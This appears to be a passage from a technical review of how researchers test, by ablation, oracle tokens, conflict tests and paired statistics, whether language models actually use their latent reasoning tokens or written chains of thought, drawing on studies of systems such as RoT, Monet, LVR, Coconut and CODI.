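Wei and colleagues applied most of these tests to RoT and DLR-SFT, which solve math word problems with a short run of internal tokens instead of written steps. Both systems take their training targets from pictures of written solutions. In *Render-of-Thought* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), RoT's language model first learns to produce vectors like those that a vision encoder computes from such a picture. A later training stage drops this target and trains the model only to finish its reasoning and give the correct answer, with the question in its input.

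*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DLR, which sorts image features into a fixed vocabulary of codes. The language model learns to generate these codes the same way it generates words. DLR-SFT, the version without reinforcement learning, also has the question in its context when it answers.

The table gives accuracy on the same 300 problems from GSM8K-Aug, a set of grade-school math problems.

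| Change | RoT | DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 53% |
| Another problem's content | 42% | 53% |
| The same content for every problem | 43% | 53% |
| Noise of matching size | 1% | 52% |
| Channel deleted | 1% | 51% |
| Channel kept, question removed | 2% | 1% |

RoT needs vectors of the kind it normally produces, but they can come from any problem. When it was given another problem's vectors, 98% of its answers stayed the same. In training, RoT always had such vectors before it answered, which probably explains why it fails so completely when they are deleted or replaced with noise. Wei and colleagues describe the vectors as interchangeable control signals.

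The tests did not include oracle content, so they do not show whether RoT could use better vectors. If RoT's own vectors are very similar to each other, swapping them would change little whether or not it could use better ones. A decoder recovered only 1% of the arithmetic steps from these vectors, so they seem to contain little information about the problem.

Interchangeable vectors may still help. Wang and colleagues report that RoT solved 37.8% of the full test set, compared with 26.2% for the same base model trained to answer directly. Since vectors from another problem work almost as well, little of this gain can come from problem-specific reasoning in the vectors. The extra computation is one possible source.

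DLR-SFT bypasses its codes. None of the four changes to the codes lowered its accuracy by more than 2 points, so its answers must come mostly from the question, the only other input. Its 1% accuracy without the question fits this conclusion but would be weak evidence by itself, because DLR-SFT had not learned to answer without a question. Removing it could have broken the model just as missing vectors broke RoT.

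Ablation gives very different results when a model uses the channel. Wei and colleagues trained their system, CALR, to pass answers through its vectors. Replacing those vectors with another problem's cut accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the model could still see the question. Removing the question and keeping the original vectors left accuracy at 61.9%.

The DLR-SFT figures come from Wei and colleagues' reproduction of the system. The reproduction scored 53% on the sample but 44.0% on the full test set. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the system's accuracy may depend on details of the test setup. The comparisons in the table are more reliable because they all use the same model and problems.

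### Replacements that mislead

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that an ablation's result depends on choices researchers often leave unstated, including what they replace the original content with and how they measure the effect.

#### Unnatural content

Monet is one of the models with latent visual tokens that Viveiros and colleagues tested. On VisCoT, a set of questions about images, the version without reinforcement learning scored 76% when it ran normally, 78% when it skipped the tokens, and 75% with tokens from an unrelated image, so it didn't need the information in them. Replacing the tokens with zeros cut the score to 41% because the zeros disrupted the model. That drop alone would have suggested that the model relied heavily on its tokens.

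*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's internal states and that we have no reason to expect it to be neutral. Instead of zero, researchers sometimes use the average over many examples, or the constant that harms the model's performance least. An average can also be unnatural, because it may not resemble any of the vectors that were averaged.

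Viveiros and colleagues reason that one harmless replacement, if it contains no information about the answer, is enough to show that the model can reach its usual accuracy without the channel's usual content. A harmful replacement is weaker evidence because it may have damaged something else. Which replacements are harmless can vary with the data. On GQA, another set of questions about images, skipping the tokens cut the same Monet model's accuracy from 70.2% to 33.1%, while using tokens from an unrelated image left it at 69.8%. Real content from another example did little harm in either test, so it is the safest first choice.

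A replacement that produces sensible behavior may still put the model in an internal state that doesn't arise in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common intervention methods all moved internal states away from their natural range. Such a shift can change the model's answer by activating a path that normally does nothing. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a demonstration of this, along with a dispute about how often it happens in practice. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the path being tested.

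An ablation can also stop a model from answering at all. When Viveiros and colleagues disturbed the tokens of the Monet version trained with reinforcement learning, the model sometimes described the image and then stopped. They added "Therefore, the final answer is" and let it continue. Counting these missing answers as wrong would exaggerate the model's reliance on its tokens, so it helps to read a sample of the outputs.

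#### Blanks that carry information

A blank can reveal something about an example if some kinds of example have more blanks than others. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies systems in which one network hides unimportant inputs and another makes predictions from the rest. In one case, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The first network can set the temperature to 0 on every warm day, and the second can learn that 0 means "warm". The predictions stay perfect, so the temperature seems unimportant on warm days even though it determines the sales.

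One remedy is to replace a hidden value with a random draw from that input's own distribution. If the first network hides a temperature, for example, the second network receives a randomly drawn temperature and can't easily detect that the real one is hidden.

If a team blanks the channel in every test example, the model can't use the blank to tell one example from another. But the blank can still affect the model's answers if the channel was sometimes missing in training. For instance, if photographs of empty rooms never had notes, the model may have learned that a missing note means an empty room. Replacing each chain of reasoning with noise of the same length can also leak information, because a long stretch of noise may still indicate a hard problem.

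#### Parts that compensate

Deleting one part of a network may have little effect because other parts make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer had a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but deleting it lowers that score by only 0.2, other parts made up for the remaining 0.3. Later parts can also work worse after a deletion, and the drop in score then overstates what the component contributed.

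Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. In their account, these parts always push against the component's signal, and removing the signal removes what they were pushing against. They tested this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting the main component's signal, they set it to different strengths, λ. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the correct judgment was close to a straight line:

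contribution = a + γλ,

where a is the component's contribution at λ = 0. If γ is negative, the component pushes against the main signal, and its contribution rises as that signal weakens. A part that switched on only after damage would show a bend instead of a line. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines based on three strengths also predicted the responses at two others fairly well.

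On this scale, the strength of a conventional ablation is uncontrolled. Setting a component to zero may remove its signal in one example and leave part of it in another. Ahmad and colleagues studied individual components, but a similar caution applies to a whole channel. If the note and the photograph both show two dogs, a model that normally reads the note may switch to the photograph when the note is missing. So if deleting the channel has no effect, the model can work without it but may still use it when it is available.

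#### Information that the model doesn't use

Decoding information from the channel can't replace an ablation, because the model may not use that information. A decoder run on DLR-SFT's codes recovered 53% of the arithmetic steps in the correct solution. Only 13% of the steps matched when Wei and colleagues compared the same decoded text with another problem's solution. The codes therefore clearly contained reasoning about the right problem, but the model's answers hardly depended on them.

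Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, took a small network that compresses and reconstructs 16 features and trained its output stage to stop reporting one of them. They then measured how well different signals separated inputs with the feature from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's output scored 0.504, but a probe of its internal state scored 0.867, so the internal state still carried information about the feature. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent either. When training could also change the part that compresses the features, a linear probe scored only 0.511, yet in related experiments more flexible predictors still found traces of the feature.

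Attention weights, which set how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, have the same weakness. When RoT answered, the vectors received 39% of the attention it divided between them and the question, although the vectors were interchangeable. Viveiros and colleagues found that one version of LanteRn gave more attention to zeros than to its own tokens.

### Counting changed answers

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate, because another set of questions would give a slightly different score. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

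√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 80% accuracy on 400 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%.

An ablation reruns the same questions, so the normal and ablated scores can be compared question by question. If the two runs used different questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of almost 3 points, and a fall of 4 points could easily be chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point with exams: a 10-point gap between two students means more if both took the same exam than if they took exams from different years. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever practicable.

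For a paired comparison, a team counts the questions on which the result changed. *TIVS* (2026) writes the relation as

change in the number of correct answers = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong).

Suppose an ablation turns 20 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, so that accuracy on the 400 questions falls from 80% to 76%. If the ablation made no difference to accuracy, each of the 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time. This is the exact form of *McNemar's test*, which detects a fall that would have looked like chance in an unpaired comparison.

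Now suppose that 20 answers change in each direction. Accuracy stays at 80%, even though the ablation changed the result on one question in ten. DLR-SFT shows a milder version of this. Its accuracy was 53% both with its own codes and with another problem's, but about 7% of its answers changed, or roughly 21 of 300. The codes affected a few answers without making the model more accurate overall. (Some of these changes may have been from one wrong answer to another, which the formula doesn't count.)

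Some answers change after almost any alteration to the input, so the count of changed answers needs a control. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by 4.3 points on average. A team that swaps notes could make a similarly irrelevant change to the input and count the answers that change.

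Random sampling also changes answers. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, two identical runs differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for p = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise from repeated runs on the original questions and subtracted it to get the 4.3 points. It is simpler to make the model always choose its most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness but not the sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

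A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Viveiros and colleagues tested six model versions on three benchmarks and counted a model as relying on its tokens only if it scored significantly higher when run normally than with every replacement. None of the 18 combinations met this criterion. The rule guards against errors like the one with Monet's zeros, but it can miss a small effect, especially on a benchmark with only 191 questions. To support a claim of bypass, a team should decide beforehand how large a drop in score would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes a drop of that size.

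### Making the channel and the inputs disagree

In most tests, the channel and the other inputs support the same answer. If the note mentions two dogs and the photograph shows two dogs, the answer "two" doesn't show which one the model used. A *conflict test* changes either the channel or the other inputs so that they support different answers. Researchers then count how often the model gives the answer supported by the channel, the answer supported by the other inputs, or neither.

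Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, took questions with supporting text and edited the text so that the correct answer changed, for example by giving Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. A model wrote reasoning from the original text and from the edited text. They then paired each piece of reasoning with each version of the text and had the model answer. When the reasoning and the text came from different versions, the answer showed which one the model had followed.

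One experiment compared two ways of asking for the answer. In a *continuation*, the reasoning appeared after the text, as the model's own thinking. In a *separate call*, it appeared before the text, in a new user message. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, deleting the reasoning lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 4.7 points in both cases. But when the reasoning and the text disagreed, the model followed the text 24.0% of the time in a continuation and 78.0% of the time in a separate call.

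Across three models and two datasets, the two methods differed by at most 4.7 points in the benefit of having the reasoning, but by 29.9 to 60.6 points in the share of answers that followed the text. For two of the three models, most of the larger difference came from the order of the inputs. The result of a conflict test therefore depends on the arrangement, so a team should test a model in the arrangement it plans to use.

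Inputs in which the text and the reasoning conflict are also unusual, and a model may treat them differently from ordinary ones. A model that follows the text in these cases may still rely on the reasoning when the two agree, as the loss of accuracy after deleting the reasoning suggests.

A more demanding test checks whether swapping in another example's content produces a specific, predicted new answer. If the swap only makes the model fail, the model may be using the content as intended or may be confused. Wei and colleagues separated these possibilities in CALR by swapping a single intermediate result. For example, suppose one problem reaches 12 and then subtracts 2, while another reaches 20 and then halves it, so both answers are 10. If 20 replaces the 12 in the first problem and the model performs the remaining step, it should answer 18, which is the answer to neither problem.

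CALR generates its vectors in four blocks. The researchers replaced the second block with one from another problem and had the system regenerate the last two. The part that gives the answer still received the original second block, so the number from the other problem could reach it only through the regenerated blocks. The system gave the predicted answer in 75% of cases on one set of 120 problems and 80% on another. When the researchers instead swapped the second block only in what the answering part received, and kept the original later blocks, the system gave the predicted answer in 0.8% of cases on each set.

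## Judging latent reasoning tokens

A language model usually reasons in words. At each step, its last layer produces a vector called a *hidden state*, which the model turns into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It then picks a word, which becomes its next input. In *latent reasoning*, the model uses the hidden state itself as its next input instead of a word. After a few such steps, it goes back to words and gives its answer.

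Latent reasoning is faster than writing out the steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* that most methods use only around ten latent tokens. A vector can also hold more than a word, such as a rough picture or, in theory, several possible next steps at once. But people can't read these vectors. Latent tokens are also a derived channel, so the model may be able to answer equally well without them.

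### How models learn to produce latent tokens

In latent *visual* reasoning, each training example has an image and a question (x), an answer text (y) and a helper image that shows a useful intermediate step. An encoder turns the helper image into K vectors, z*, which serve as the oracle content. The model learns to generate its own vectors, ẑ, that resemble them. Viveiros and colleagues write the training loss as

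loss = average of −log p(y_t | y_<t, z, x) + γ · average of ℓ(ẑ_k, z*_k).

The first term rewards the model for predicting each word of the answer text. The second, the alignment term, has weight γ and pulls each generated token toward its target.

The z in the first term can be either the oracle tokens or the model's own. *Teacher forcing* uses the oracle tokens, so the model learns to answer from correct tokens and to predict each latent token from correct earlier ones. This gives a cleaner training signal, but oracle tokens aren't available in normal use, so the model then has to work with tokens it never trained on. The alternative is to use the model's own tokens during training as well.

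Viveiros and colleagues studied four systems. LVR and LanteRn use teacher forcing and take their targets from a crop of the original image. LVR encodes the whole image and selects the features that belong to the crop, while LanteRn encodes the crop separately. Monet takes its targets from the hidden states of a second model that receives the crop, and feeds its own tokens back during training. ILVR generates several blocks of latent tokens and takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of itself. Some versions then go through reinforcement learning (RL), which drops the second term and rewards correct answers.

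### Replacing the tokens in visual models

The researchers ran each system normally and then with four uninformative replacements for its latent reasoning tokens: tokens from an unrelated image, random noise, zeros, and no tokens. They used BLINK, which tests visual perception, and V*, which asks about small details in large images. For every model version on both benchmarks, at least one replacement kept accuracy within 2 points of the normal score.

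The replacements had different effects. LVR's accuracy on BLINK rose from 68% to 76% when zeros replaced its latent tokens. ILVR's accuracy on V* fell from 63% to 46% when it skipped the tokens, but was 65% with zeros. Testing only one harmful replacement would have given the wrong impression, as with the zeros that disrupted Monet.

These results could mean that the models were able to use latent tokens but generated poor ones. To check this, the researchers supplied oracle content on VisCoT, a dataset that marks the region of each image that matters for the question. LVR, LanteRn and Monet had all been trained mainly on VisCoT. The table gives accuracy on 3,000 questions.

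| Model | Own tokens | Oracle tokens | Best uninformative replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| LVR | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| LanteRn, before RL | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| LanteRn, after RL | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Monet, before RL | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| Monet, after RL | 83% | 86% | 85% |

Oracle tokens never beat the best of the four replacements by more than 1 point. Picking the best of four raises the replacement score, but only slightly because there are so many questions. Better tokens would therefore have helped these models little.

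Two further benchmarks were less informative. On GQA, ILVR scored 83.9% under every condition, but it generated latent tokens for only 1.1% of the questions, so replacing them could barely affect the score. Such a result is hard to interpret without counting how often the model uses its latent mode. On BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, Monet before RL scored 36.3% with its own tokens and at most 31.1% with a replacement. The drop may mean that it used its tokens, but always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%.

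### Changing what the tokens are worth

Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data, because tokens made from a crop add little when the model can already see the image. They tested this explanation by training LanteRn on three kinds of data.

A comparison model was trained with blank pause tokens in place of LanteRn's latent tokens. It gets the same number of extra steps as LanteRn, so any difference between the two must come from what the tokens contain or from training the model to produce them. Because the comparison model was trained with blank tokens, a low score can't be due to unfamiliar input.

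The table gives accuracy. Except in the last row, the model is LanteRn.

| Tokens at test time | Ordinary images | Masked images | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated example | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| The model's own | – | – | 33% |
| Pause tokens (separate model) | 79% | 59% | 34% |

#### Ordinary images

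The first experiment used LanteRn's usual training data, minus the roughly 30% of questions that a large model had answered correctly without the image. LanteRn with oracle tokens did no better than the model with pause tokens.

A tie like this may mean that the crops added no useful information, or that they were useful but the direct route was quicker to learn. In either case, the helper images did not improve the results with this training method. A team can find this out early, because the pause-token model needs neither an encoder for the helper images nor an alignment loss.

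#### Masked images

In the second experiment, the researchers hid the relevant region of the input image but still made the latent tokens from the original crop. The tokens now contained information that was available nowhere else, which made them an external channel instead of a derived one. LanteRn learned to use them, and replacing them lowered its score by 14 to 16 points.

In the other 59% of cases, the question and the rest of the image were enough. Accuracy was 4 points lower with oracle tokens than with ordinary images, which the researchers attribute to detail lost when the encoder compresses the crop. The experiment shows that LanteRn can read its latent tokens, but it doesn't test reasoning, because the tokens only supply a missing part of the image.

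#### Rotated shapes

In the third experiment, the model saw the whole input and could in principle solve each puzzle from it. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape A, the same shape after a rotation (B), and a different shape C. The model has to apply the same rotation to C and choose the result from four options. The pause-token model scored only 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while LanteRn scored 86% with oracle tokens. The oracle tokens helped by sparing the model work that it did badly, which is the purpose of a derived channel.

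Oracle tokens may make the puzzle easier than it sounds. In the paper's sample item, the question text already names the rotation, and the helper image is labeled as showing shape C after the rotation. The rotated shape is the correct option without its color, so the model would only have to find the matching option. If so, the 86% shows that LanteRn can use a picture of the solution, but not whether it could use a picture of an intermediate step.

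### Using the channel and filling it

On the rotation puzzles, LanteRn did no better with its own tokens (33%) than the other model did with pause tokens (34%). With the better data, the model had learned to use the channel but not to put useful information into it. These are separate problems, and a team may see no gain in accuracy until it fixes both.

Viveiros and colleagues compared the tokens each model generated for a question with the oracle tokens for all 300 questions in a VisCoT sample. The most similar oracle tokens were those for the same question in 0.3% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the model, and chance would give 0.3%. In at least 99% of comparisons, the generated tokens were closer to tokens the model had generated for another question than to the oracle tokens for their own question.

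The alignment term does little to prevent this. When a model can't tell which of several targets is right, it minimizes expected squared error by guessing their average, which is much the same for every example. If the targets have an average cosine similarity of s with one another, a fixed vector pointing in their average direction has an average similarity of about √s with them. For the rotation puzzles, s is 0.90, so a model that produced the same tokens for every puzzle could reach a similarity of about 0.95 with the correct ones. A team that tracks only the alignment loss could mistake this for success. Viveiros and colleagues recommend also tracking how similar the generated tokens are to one another.

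Errors that build up from token to token explain part of the problem. LVR's seventh latent token had a similarity of 0.43 with its target when LVR generated all the tokens before it, and 0.48 when it was given six correct ones. But even the first token, which has no latent tokens before it, reached only 0.48. Most of the error therefore doesn't come from earlier mistakes, and removing teacher forcing alone is unlikely to fix it.

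### Tracing the effect from input to answer

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions using causal mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect passes through an intermediate variable. If latent tokens carry information from the input to the answer, changing the input should change the tokens, and changing the tokens should change the answer.

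For the first link, they ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and ran a third model, Mirage, on a set of route-planning puzzles. (This model is unrelated to the paper *Mirage* by Asadi and colleagues.) Tokens at the same position were very similar across questions, even across different kinds of task. They also became more alike as generation went on. LVR's tokens had collapsed by the second step and Monet's by the fifth.

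To test the second link, they gave Monet the same vector at every latent position of every question. Its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. Mirage scored 77.0% normally and between 76.2% and 77.2% with three kinds of replacement. When the replacement values were close to zero, its score dropped to 35.5% because the model began to repeat itself.

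The tokens had collapsed, so replacing them with a constant can't show whether the models could have used better ones. Only the oracle experiment by Viveiros and colleagues tests this, and it covers Monet and LVR but not Mirage.

To test whether the tokens contained visual information, Li and colleagues also wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about image regions that Monet had already been asked about, for example about a different property of the same object. Monet answered 76.67% correctly when given the image, but when given only its latent tokens, it did worse than models that guessed from the text. The test had only 30 questions, however, and Monet had not learned to answer without an image. The tokens might also have stored only the property needed to answer the original question.

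#### Replacing latent tokens with descriptions

As an alternative, the researchers had a model describe each helper image in words and trained a system called CapImagine to write such descriptions before answering. They first filtered Monet's training set from 125,000 examples to 17,000, because many questions were ambiguous or had answers that conflicted with the image. The table gives accuracy on V* and on two versions of HR-Bench, which uses high-resolution images.

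| Model and training data | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, all data | 83.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| Monet, filtered data | 79.6% | 70.7% | 67.9% |
| One placeholder token, filtered data | 82.7% | 74.1% | 69.8% |
| CapImagine, filtered data | 85.9% | 74.1% | 70.7% |

CapImagine beat Monet on all three benchmarks, but so did the version in the third row, which replaces the description with a single placeholder token, much like a pause token. That version beat Monet by 1.9 to 3.4 points on the same data. The descriptions added 3.2 points on V*, or about 6 of its 191 questions, and at most 0.9 points on HR-Bench. On a fourth benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, filtering the data raised the placeholder version's score from 46.1% to 53.5%, and adding the descriptions raised it to 54.8%. Much of CapImagine's lead therefore came from cleaner data and from leaving out the latent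 tokens. The researchers also picked CapImagine's best checkpoint during training, which may have helped it a little.

They did find that CapImagine depends on its descriptions. When another model rewrote the descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This is a harsher test than the one they used on Monet, because a constant vector doesn't support any particular answer. Using a description of an unrelated image would have been closer to the Monet test.

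Li and colleagues stress the "not yet" in their title. They don't reject latent reasoning as such, and they point out that language is too coarse for some visual detail.

#### Newer visual systems

Several later papers build on these findings. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) separately changes the latent tokens' contents, the markers around them and their format, because a model can depend on the markers without storing anything in the tokens. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) replaces the latent tokens that receive the most attention from the answer and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. It reports a larger drop for its own model, ReaLVR. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes a model that loses access to the image, except through the latent tokens, before it answers.

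### Latent reasoning without images

Results for text-only models are more mixed. Most studies examine Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps with latent tokens in stages. CODI trains one model to reason both in words and in latent tokens, and trains a key hidden state from the latent reasoning to match the one from the written reasoning.

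#### Logic puzzles and arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both methods on two small base models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent tokens each. They used math problems from GSM8K-Aug and logic puzzles from PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A puzzle might say, among many irrelevant statements, that Ann is a lorp, every lorp is a zim and every zim is a quell, and then ask whether Ann is a quell or a brap.

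In the first test, the latent reasoning was cut short to find when the answer stopped changing. On the logic puzzles, the models needed on average at most 4% of their latent tokens, and often none. In arithmetic they needed 23% to 69%. In the second test, each latent token was replaced with the average token for its position. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points, but in arithmetic it fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points. The table compares the arithmetic results with those of the same base models trained to answer directly.

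| Model | Own tokens | Average tokens | Trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 7.1% | 16.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 10.7% | 16.8% |
| Coconut, Llama | 35.7% | 29.9% | 30.1% |
| CODI, Llama | 56.0% | 31.0% | 30.1% |

With average tokens, the Llama models did about as well as a model that answers directly, so their gains from latent reasoning seem to depend on content specific to the problem. The GPT-2 models did worse than such a model, either because they had lost some ability to answer directly or because the average tokens also disrupted them.

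Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the latent tokens and looked for the steps of a correct solution, also allowing numbers from the question. They found all the steps in 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models solved, but found steps from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time. They note that finding the steps doesn't prove that the model used them.

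The logic results conflict with an earlier interpretation of Coconut. Its developers had suggested that the latent tokens search through several lines of reasoning at once, because early tokens gave some probability to several candidates. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading candidate at that point was already the model's final answer.

#### Gains that come from training

Even if latent tokens make no difference on logic puzzles, latent models may do well on them because of their training data. On ProsQA, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 98.0%, while the same base model trained to answer directly scored 76.0%, but Coconut had also seen written solutions during training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after latent tokens, so that all three modes shared the same training data. With GPT-2, the direct and latent modes of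 the Coconut version both scored 94.2% on ProsQA. The model had learned something from the solutions that it could use without intermediate steps.

In arithmetic, latent tokens changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with the direct mode of the same model, which looks like a much smaller benefit than the table above suggests. The comparison shows that training data can account for an apparent benefit, but it probably understates what latent tokens can do in arithmetic, because learning three modes at once also weakened latent reasoning. CODI with Llama scored 56.0% with only the standard CODI training, but 33.7% in the latent mode of the combined model.

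#### Pretrained models and models trained from scratch

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found the same bypass on ProsQA in Coconut versions of four pretrained models. Deleting the latent tokens lowered the score by at most 1.0 point. When they decoded the hidden states, the final answer dominated from the first step. In a model that reasoned in words, the next correct link in the chain dominated, and the final answer did so only at the end. They conclude that Coconut computes the answer while processing the question and then copies it through its latent tokens.

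Small models trained on the task from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified version of ProsQA, deleting the latent tokens cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. There were also signs that the tokens in such models represented several possible next steps at once. But each puzzle offers two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The much lower score suggests that the deletion also disrupted how the model gives its answer, so the drop may overstate how much reasoning the tokens held.

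Pretraining seems to affect whether a model can do without latent tokens, and depth may too. Extra layers could help because each one adds a step of computation before the answer. Without latent tokens, an eight-layer model trained from scratch scored 53.0%, keeping more of its accuracy than the two-layer model did. But a twelve-layer model trained from scratch fell from 91.2% to 34.1%, while pretrained GPT-2, which also has twelve layers, lost no accuracy. The pretrained models and those trained from scratch did not solve exactly the same puzzles, however.

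#### Transplants and targeted edits

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that latent tokens hold a plan that can be transferred between problems. They copied all the latent tokens from one problem into another and report that this biased the model toward the first problem's answer.

Their figures give this claim little support. Transplanting latent reasoning changed 2.5% of the answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. The paper also gives a "directional" rate of 48.3% for the latent transplant. If this is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, it is about what chance would produce. Removing the latent tokens changed 10.7% of the answers, more than filling them with another problem's content did. RoT showed the same pattern more strongly.

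Targeted edits had larger effects. Turning one early token toward a token from a similar solved problem changed 21.5% of the answers, and shifting it in the direction that most favored the correct answer changed 24.1%. Changing that token can therefore change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model itself puts useful information there. The researchers also had to use the correct answer to calculate the second edit.

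### Why the results differ

The table compares the text-only studies that replaced or deleted all the latent tokens and measured accuracy. It also includes two results from Chen and colleagues, one for RoT and one for CoLaR, a method that compresses several written tokens into each latent one.

| Study | Model | Task | Replacement | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut and CODI | Logic | Average tokens | −0.1 to +0.2 |
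| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut and CODI | Arithmetic | Average tokens | −31.5 to −5.8 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Coconut, pretrained | Logic | None (deleted) | −1.0 to 0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Coconut, from scratch | Simplified logic | None (deleted) | −80.7 to −42.2 |
| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | Coconut | General knowledge | Another question's tokens | −3.4 to +0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | CoLaR | Arithmetic | Replaced content | −26.3 |
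| Chen and colleagues | RoT | Arithmetic | Replaced content | −0.7 |

The best evidence is about how the task affects whether the tokens matter. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same methods, base models and replacement for every task, and the tokens mattered only in arithmetic. This fits the idea that a derived channel is useful to the extent that it saves the model work. A pretrained model can apparently learn to solve the logic puzzles while reading them, but a math problem with several steps is harder to finish in one pass.

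Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also found a difference between tasks. They set one latent token at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to math problems, but mostly under 10% of the answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions. Part of this gap may come from the answer format, since a small disturbance can change a number more easily than it can change which option a model picks. The zeros themselves may also have disrupted the models.

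The strength of the base model probably matters too. In the same study, stronger base models changed fewer answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar pattern for Coconut, which lost 26.0 points in arithmetic with GPT-2 but only 5.8 with Llama. CODI lost 31.5 points with GPT-2 and 25.0 with Llama, so a stronger base model doesn't always make the tokens dispensable.

Replacing latent tokens can affect two methods very differently, even on the same task. When Chen and colleagues replaced the tokens on grade-school math problems, CoLaR's accuracy fell from 27.33% to 1.00%, while RoT's went from 24.33% to 23.67%. We therefore can't infer how one latent reasoner will behave from a study of another. CoLaR and RoT differ in more than one respect, so we also can't tell from this result which difference is responsible.

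Some studies test a model on a task for which it never learned to use latent tokens. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained Coconut on logic puzzles and then swapped its latent tokens between questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. Training on the puzzles did not reward the model for storing facts about history or medicine in its latent tokens, and the other studies suggest that it may not have needed the tokens even for the puzzles. The swap still changed 8% to 23% of the answers across four models, but without a control for irrelevant changes, it is unclear how much of this came from the tokens' content.

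## Judging written chains of reasoning

A language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is a derived channel like latent tokens. The model can usually still see the question when it answers, so it also has a direct route. But people can read a chain of thought, unlike latent tokens, so they are more likely to take it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

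### Four tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents four tests that later studies still build on. Each changes the reasoning and checks what happens to the answer.

1. **Cut the reasoning short** and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is the same as with the full text, the missing part didn't change it.
2. **Corrupt a step** and let the model write the rest. If the answer changes, the model probably used the corrupted text. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the step or may have noticed the error and fixed it.
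3. **Replace the reasoning with filler**, such as a row of dots. If accuracy holds up, the extra computation was enough. If it falls, the extra computation may still have helped in the original, because the model never learned to make use of dots.
4. **Paraphrase the reasoning.** If accuracy holds up, the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording.

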